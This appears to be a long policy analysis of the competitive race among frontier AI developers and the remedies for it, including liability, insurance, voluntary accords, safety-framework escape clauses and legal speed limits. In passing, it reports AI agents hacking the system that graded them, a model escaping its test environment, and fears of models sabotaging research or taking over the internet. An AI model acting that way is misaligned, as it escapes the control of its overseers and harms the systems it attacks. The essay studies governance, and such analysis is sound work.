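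This works only if the insurer can tell the two developers apart. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to make policyholders more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. If both developers paid the same premium, a developer would still gain 18 by being fast. It might even become less careful, because the insurer's money would be at risk instead of its own. An insurer would therefore need to examine models, training runs and internal use, which would require the same scarce evaluators that the safety laws require.

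Evidence from the oil and gas industry is encouraging. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of producers in Texas, which had made it harder for companies to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Environmental outcomes among small producers improved, and their output fell. But Texas had thousands of wells and a long record of spills from which to estimate the risk, while insurers have no such record for an AI system that escapes control.

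Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Other insurers see a market, and *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB have begun to sell cover designed for AI. If a government required developers to carry catastrophe cover that no insurer would sell, the requirement would work as a ban.

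### A shared pool

Developers could also form a mutual insurer, a company whose policyholders own it and share its losses. Each developer would then have a financial reason to find out whether the others were cutting their safety work. American nuclear utilities have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and considers the industry's internal safety ratings when it sets premiums.

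The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out how the US nuclear industry pays for harm to the public. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further help to give. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million, and reactor owners did not have to contribute.

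Four frontier developers could match the $16 billion by contributing $4 billion each, which the richest could afford. But their pool would cover less than a sixth of the $100 billion loss that Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe. A failure that affected several developers' models at once could also exhaust every member's funds.

Sharing the loss equally would weaken the incentive to be careful. If the two developers in the example each paid half of any damages, a fast one would bear only half of the risk it added, and the damages would have to exceed 240, rather than 120, to deter it. A pool could restore the original threshold by charging fast members the full cost of their extra risk, but this again depends on inspections. Members would be inspecting their competitors, and might be lenient with one another if that kept everyone's premiums low.

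The purpose of Price-Anderson also fits badly with slowing a race. Congress capped liability because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if a government's main aim is to compensate victims. In an AI race, a cap below the real harm would reduce what developers pay for the damage they cause by moving fast.

### Laws that governments have tried

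California came close to adopting a liability regime in 2024, when the Legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Anthropic had opposed an earlier version, asking legislators to drop most enforcement before a catastrophe and rely on liability after one as a deterrent. Weil replied that nobody could hold a company liable after human extinction.

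Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Legislators left its duty of reasonable care out of SB 53 a year later.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU still has a broader Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Individuals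 can claim compensation under it for injuries and damaged property, so it would not help a bank that lost money in a cyberattack.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs.

Other bills would reduce liability in return for safety work. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a legal defence against injury claims if they passed an audit by a state-licensed body. It stalled in committee that year. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers that publish technical details about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. The effect of such a bargain on a race would depend on the audit. If auditors refused to certify a rushed model, its developer would face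 full liability while a careful rival had protection. If they certified it, the expected cost of 0.15 times the damages would disappear, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than it has now.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented or imitated characters, are an early test of whether claimants can collect compensation. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024, alleging that its chatbot was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The parties did not publish the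 amounts.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNN reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. The company told the court that high costs, possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators had left it short of cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's court declaration, which put losses in August at $8 million to $9 million a month, enough that they could have ruined the company without any lawsuits.

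The winning bids for Character.ai's assets came to about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists bids of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Only $24.7 million of the first bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

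Anyone whose claim remains unpaid will have to collect from that money, from insurance or from other defendants. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that the platform's buyer signed in November also required the court to find that the buyer would not be liable for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. In an American bankruptcy, lawsuits against the company normally stop, and people with injury claims are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the case. The court documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not address how the lawsuits would be treated. The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, so the claimants' share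 was still uncertain.

Some families obtained settlements. They had also sued Google, a richer defendant, which had rehired the company's founders and joined the settlement. Shavell had suggested this remedy in 1986, arguing that liability should extend to parties with their own assets and some control over the injurer. Liability also seems to have changed the product. After the lawsuits, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though regulators were also pressing it.

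Character.AI was much smaller than a frontier developer, and the alleged harms fell far short of a catastrophe. The same problem can arise wherever young companies sell risky AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes it among start-ups that offer legal help, but warns that liability alone can also make companies too cautious about a new technology.

### Proof, delay and distance

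Garcia could at least identify the chatbot her son had used. The victims of a cyberattack on a power grid might not know which model the attackers had used, or whether a different one would have worked just as well. Some contributions to a race are even harder to link to a particular harm. Weil gives the example of a company that releases its model's parameters or publishes its methods, which helps competitors catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry. If one of the leaders then causes a disaster, no court is likely to hold the first company responsible.

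Lawsuits are also slow compared with the race among developers. Garcia's case took more than a year to settle, even without a trial. A developer that expects to win or lose its market within six months may care little about damages it might owe in three years, especially if winning would make it rich enough to pay them. Insurance premiums avoid this delay, and so would a power to block releases.

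An American court can order a foreign developer to pay damages, but it may be unable to enforce the order if the company has few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Such treaties would be of little use against a state project, because governments are generally immune from these lawsuits and their officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages.

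## The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments value their speed and reach. A company can keep a promise in every country where it operates, without waiting for a legislature or a court to act. The six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 agreed to outside audits more than a year before Illinois will require them. The companies that made safety pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024 included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, against which an American court would have had trouble enforcing its rulings.

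Commitments also let developers use what they know. A company's engineers are often the first to notice a new danger, and they can change a test within days of finding that it misses something. Legislators can later copy what works, as California did with safety frameworks.

Supporters also hope that companies will compete on safety. Rules and liability are meant to penalize companies for rushing, whereas a good reputation would help careful companies attract staff and customers from careless ones.

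### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "race to the top". He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A company that improves the whole industry's habits therefore also reduces the danger from models it didn't build.

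Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He stresses that "race to the top" doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

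Once a rival copies a practice, the company that introduced it no longer stands out, though either would still lose recruits by dropping it.

The history of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so political pressure may explain part of the sequence. Amodei's own evidence is his recollection, without figures, and the company he runs profits from its reputation for safety.

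Amodei also admits to a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster. A company that follows his strategy therefore adds to the pressure it wants to counteract. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily test his conclusion.

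### What customers pay for

The influence of customers is easier to model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The agencies then bargain with it over fees, add their own safety training if they wish, and compete for customers. Only the agencies lose money directly from accidents.

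An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from the others. Part of its gain is their loss. Each agency therefore tends to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. With *m* agencies, a small reduction in one agency's costs is worth

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much to that agency as to the industry, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar their services are. If there are five agencies and γ is 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. This is a race to the top in a fairly literal sense, although fierce competition can also reduce profits so much that the agencies have less reason to invest.

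The provider, by contrast, pays for all of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. In the model, a provider that charges a flat subscription and has enough bargaining power to take half of each agency's gain will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This assumes that its training data transfers only moderately well to the agencies' work (a value of 0.5) and that the agencies are adding data of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately. A legal minimum for the provider's safety training would raise total investment, though Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

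Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the part of the result that favours competition applies mainly to their customers. The main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI would push each other towards more safety work or less. It also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but it has little commercial reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same model to design a weapon.

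### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

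1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
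4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust questions. The Accord has no penalties, and none of its four layers limits the speed of development. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

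The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The text leaves room for later laws, and Washington was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

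At the signing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the technology needs public confidence, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that companies earn trust through safety. The need for public trust gives the signatories a better reason to cooperate than Trump's moral appeal does. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, each company has an interest in its rivals' precautions. But a careless company can also benefit from trust in the industry while others do the work of maintaining it.

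The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings. But its members would still be directors of a company competing to win, and the Accord doesn't punish a board that fails to act on a warning.

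It is too early to say whether the Accord has changed much. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do so before the signing. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include limits on speed and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the signing that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might protect those decisions from shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

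The government has a separate voluntary scheme for testing models. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The details were still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them. Some test results may need to stay secret, but secrecy interferes with a race to the top because recruits and customers can't reward a company for meeting conditions they aren't allowed to see.

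Some critics saw the government's interest in testing as proof that voluntary methods had failed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called an early version of the plan "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

### What became of earlier promises

The Accord was the third large set of commitments in just over three years. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to publish reports on what each important new model could do.

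In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure public evidence, they may be unfair to a company that improved its security but had good reason to keep the details secret. Low scores are stronger evidence of failure on the promise to publish reports, because keeping that promise requires disclosure.

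Companies kept some important promises. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic let the American and British governments' AI institutes test several models before release, although no law required it. Google was less reliable. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no safety information about it until roughly three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, which Google denied.

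At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined them later. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025, including xAI, which had published only a draft and finished it in August. Most signatories therefore published a framework, some of them late, but publishing one doesn't show whether a company would keep its promise to stop, which would matter most in a race.

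Developers have a worse record of keeping expensive promises. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

### Promises that depend on rivals

By April 2025, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all allowed for the possibility that a competitor would be less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published that month, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own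 safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. It treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It also warns that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision from 2024. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without proper ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

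Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it had committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In the new version, it promised a delay only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, *Time* reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The change is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The new promise also applies only while the company leads, so a company six months ahead of its rivals would be bound to pause for only about six months.

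The case for such clauses is stronger than it may seem. In the example with two developers, one that stays careful while its rival is fast can expect 17, and by joining in it can expect 35. A threat to join in can also discourage the rival from starting. Suppose that the payoffs build up evenly over the length of the race. A rival that is fast throughout, but alone for only a fraction *f* of the time, can expect

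68*f* + 35(1 − *f*).

This exceeds the 50 it would get from joint care only if *f* is more than about 45%. A developer that quickly notices and responds to cheating can therefore make it unprofitable.

That argument holds only if each company knows what the other is doing. If a company wrongly believes its rival has cut safety work, it may cut its own, and the rival will then have a real reason to do the same. All three policies leave this judgment to the company that would benefit from relaxing its safeguards.

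The claim that a second careless company adds little risk is also doubtful. It holds in Conitzer's stag hunt, where a second player adds no risk, but in the example a second fast developer doubles the chance of disaster. Safeguards against biological weapons may be closer to the stag hunt, since a criminal needs only one unguarded model. Loss of control seems closer to the example, because each badly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong.

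These clauses can also remain in effect under laws that make safety frameworks binding. Under SB 53, a developer that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause is still following its framework.

### Punishing a broken promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when pledges work. Two companies race to complete a fixed number of development steps, and the winner takes a large prize. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it has a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

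When the prize is much larger than any income along the way, two unsafe companies do worse than two safe ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a company that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them is a "dilemma zone", where companies would be better off if all were safe but tend to become unsafe. The model represents this tendency with a population of 100 companies that copy successful strategies.

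Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and a company that refuses can race without being punished. If one company breaks its pledge, the other can slow it down, but slows itself down too. In one case, punishment reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up ahead. Companies that pledged and punished cheats became the most common type in the lower part of the dilemma zone, while in the upper part most companies were safe without pledging.

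When punishing a company that broke its pledge slowed the punisher as much as the company being punished, unsafe behaviour was more frequent and some companies made pledges they did not intend to keep. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing instead, but a weaker penalty again made companies less safe.

The successful companies in this model had something like the escape clauses in real safety policies, because they acted unsafely whenever a rival refused to pledge. But overall safety was similar in a variant where they stayed safe even then. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that pledges need an escape clause, and much more to the idea that they need a penalty. The penalty in the model is a loss of speed, but breaking the White House Accord does not slow a signatory down.

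Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as the punishment. They also mention government action against deceptive business practices. California is attempting something close to this with its claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Such lawsuits could make companies keep their promises, but they could also lead companies to promise less.

In the model, a company that openly refuses to pledge does no great harm. Han and colleagues count the freedom to refuse as an advantage over punishing all unsafe conduct, because when the risk is low, everyone gains from faster development. But that result depends on assuming that a disaster ruins only the company that took the risk. If the disaster would also harm its rivals and the public, a level of risk that suits the company may be far too high for everyone else, and voluntary pledges leave the company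 free to take it.

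## The case for changing the incentive to race

Safety rules, damages and public promises can discourage racing, but they don't reduce the reward for being first. In the example with two developers, a developer gains 18 by being fast against a careful rival, so each of these remedies has to impose a loss greater than 18 to deter it. The gain also grows with the prize. If the two were competing for 1,000 instead of 100, being fast would bring an extra 180, and a fine just above 18 would no longer deter either of them. Legislators would have to keep raising penalties as fast as the industry grew.

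People who want structural change therefore think that rules requiring care treat a symptom. A developer under pressure has a reason to look for gaps in the rules, such as a shorter test that still satisfies the auditor, and its engineers will usually find them before a regulator does. It would have less reason to look for them if being first brought smaller rewards, or if nobody could hurry. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unrestrained race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

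Proposals for structural change fall into five groups.

| Measure | What it changes in the example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule on speed | Removes the fast option | A legislature, or all the leading developers |
| A smaller prize | Narrows the 80/20 split | Developers and their investors, or a legislature |
| Fewer racers | Reduces the number of players | The companies' owners and competition authorities, or governments |
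| Limits or taxes on computing power | Makes speed scarce or expensive | Governments that control the supply of advanced chips |
| Shared research findings | Helps the slower developer keep up | Each developer, for its own findings |

### A common rule on speed

The best-known plan for a common rule is the one Amodei published on 12 September 2026. It has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments.
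2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

The common rule itself comes in the second step.

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on this work, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He was alarmed by an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within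 six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

The heads of rival companies responded the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to Berkowitz. David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that the plan was a bid for regulatory capture. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But a developer that slowed down alone would be in the position of the careful developer with a fast rival, which can expect only 17.

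On 30 November, Amodei followed up with five principles for a law. Three of them (risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators) extend the safety rules he had proposed in June. The other two concern speed. One would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The other would set capability thresholds to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) reports knowing of no earlier proposal by the head of a frontier developer for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI.

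The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a developer with such help produces a new model every 120 days. A 90-day wait before using each model to build the next would lengthen the cycle to at most 210 days, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it to at most 134. The real delay would be shorter because engineers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

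*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days for itself. This is good evidence for the structural case, because it shows a company choosing a much shorter wait than its own chief executive recommends when its rivals are free to go on.

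Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments and has made no permanent commitment to them. He also notes that six weeks is a long time when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

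OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei's first essay. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI announced another pause in late September and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

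These delays show that a developer can slow down alone for some weeks, even though both companies admit that doing so loses them ground, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay sets a developer back far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference.

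Karpf, a critic of the plan, doesn't want the company that is winning the race to decide how fast everyone may develop AI. A rule that slows all developers equally would leave Anthropic in the lead. Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

By August, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, had worked out several versions of a common rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes them. It was written a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing. The simplest version is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Another would let developers use a model for AI research only after a set period,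 perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. Nine months is at least three times Amodei's waiting period, and the wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally like the government to cap the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work creates, and the company could continue only while the estimate stayed below a limit. Their example of a limit is a 1% risk per month of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover. A company could then move quickly if it had good evidence that its work was safe. Unlike a plain speed limit, the cap would also give the company a reason to choose a safer method that needed ten times as much computing power.

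But 1% a month is a generous limit. A company that used all of it would create a risk of about 11% over a year, and four companies doing so independently would create a combined risk of about 38%. Assessors would also have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk of an event that nobody has ever observed. Lifland and colleagues admit that risk assessment is subjective, and that an incompetent or malicious government could therefore misuse the system more easily than a simpler rule.

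Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The threat of prison would deter executives even if their company couldn't pay damages.

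The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. AI already exceeds human ability in many fields, so a court would have to decide which fields, and how many, a system must exceed it in to count as superintelligent. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes, but President Trump has resisted much milder oversight and could veto the bill.

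How well a common rule works depends on which developers it covers. Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months at most.

### A smaller prize

In the example, moving 22 of the 100 from the leader to the laggard would end the race. If one developer were fast and the other careful, the fast one would get 58 instead of 80, and the careful one would get 42 instead of 20.

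| Expected payoffs (A, B) | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 35.7, 49.3 |
| A fast | 49.3, 35.7 | 35, 35 |

If B is careful, A can expect 49.3 (85% of 58) by being fast, compared with the 50 it gets by being careful. If B is fast, A can expect 35.7 (85% of 42) by being careful, compared with the 35 it gets by also being fast. Being careful is now the better choice whatever B does, and no inspector has to find out how fast anyone is going. The margin is only 0.7 in each case, so a cautious government would move more than 22.

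The result depends on who receives the money. If the leader pays its 22 to the public instead of to its rival, a careful developer with a fast rival can still expect only 17, and does better by being fast. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which being careful is the better choice only for a developer that trusts its rival to be careful too. A flat tax on every developer's profits does even less. At 27.5%, it cuts the leader's 80 to 58, but it also cuts what each developer gets when both are careful from 50 to 36.25. A developer with a careful rival can still expect 49.3 from being fast, so it does better by being fast.

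*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed proposal for sharing the prize. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In one illustration, it would pay nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Companies might sign because they think such profits are unlikely and want the goodwill now.

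The rates rise with profit, so the clause takes a larger share of a runaway winner's profits. But a company would have to earn about 14% of the world's output before it gave up 27.5% of its profits, the share that the leader loses in the example. Google's parent company would have paid almost nothing on its 2024 profits. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI, and the high thresholds suit that purpose, but they are far too high to slow a race among today's companies. The money would also go to humanity at large, so the laggard would still end up with 20.

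When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman had explained that a cap made sense when one developer might dominate AI but not when many were competing. Yet when developers are racing, a cap would help by reducing what they gain from winning, provided that every developer has one. If only one developer caps its investors' returns, it will find it harder to raise money than its rivals do.

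Public ownership is another way to share. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund owned by all American adults. This would spread wealth, but because every company would give up the same percentage, it would leave the incentive to race almost unchanged. If the fund came to control all the developers, however, it would have an incentive to make them all careful, as any single owner would.

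Researchers have hardly begun to study how such schemes would affect a race. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list windfall sharing among the policies they want researchers to model in future. The largest doubt is whether developers and governments are racing mainly for money. A tax that redistributes profits can't divide military superiority or the influence of whoever first controls a system more capable than any person.

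### Fewer racers

A merger between all the leading developers would remove the reason to race, but a merger between only some of them may not. If two of three developers merge, the remaining two companies face the same payoffs as the developers in the example. Companies are also reluctant to merge. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Altman. Amodei declined the offer.

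In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined this as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A developer that could count on its rivals to keep such a promise would have less to fear from being overtaken and could take more care.

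But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and a company that wants to continue can always find fault with a competitor. It is also hard to imagine OpenAI's investors accepting a decision to stop. In its November essay, OpenAI praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

Governments could create a joint project to develop the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international project that would be the only institution allowed to do this work, with member states banning it everywhere else. Its researchers could take as long as they needed because they would have no competitors. The members would have to agree on who ran the project and who received the benefits. A major power that stayed outside could also restart the race.

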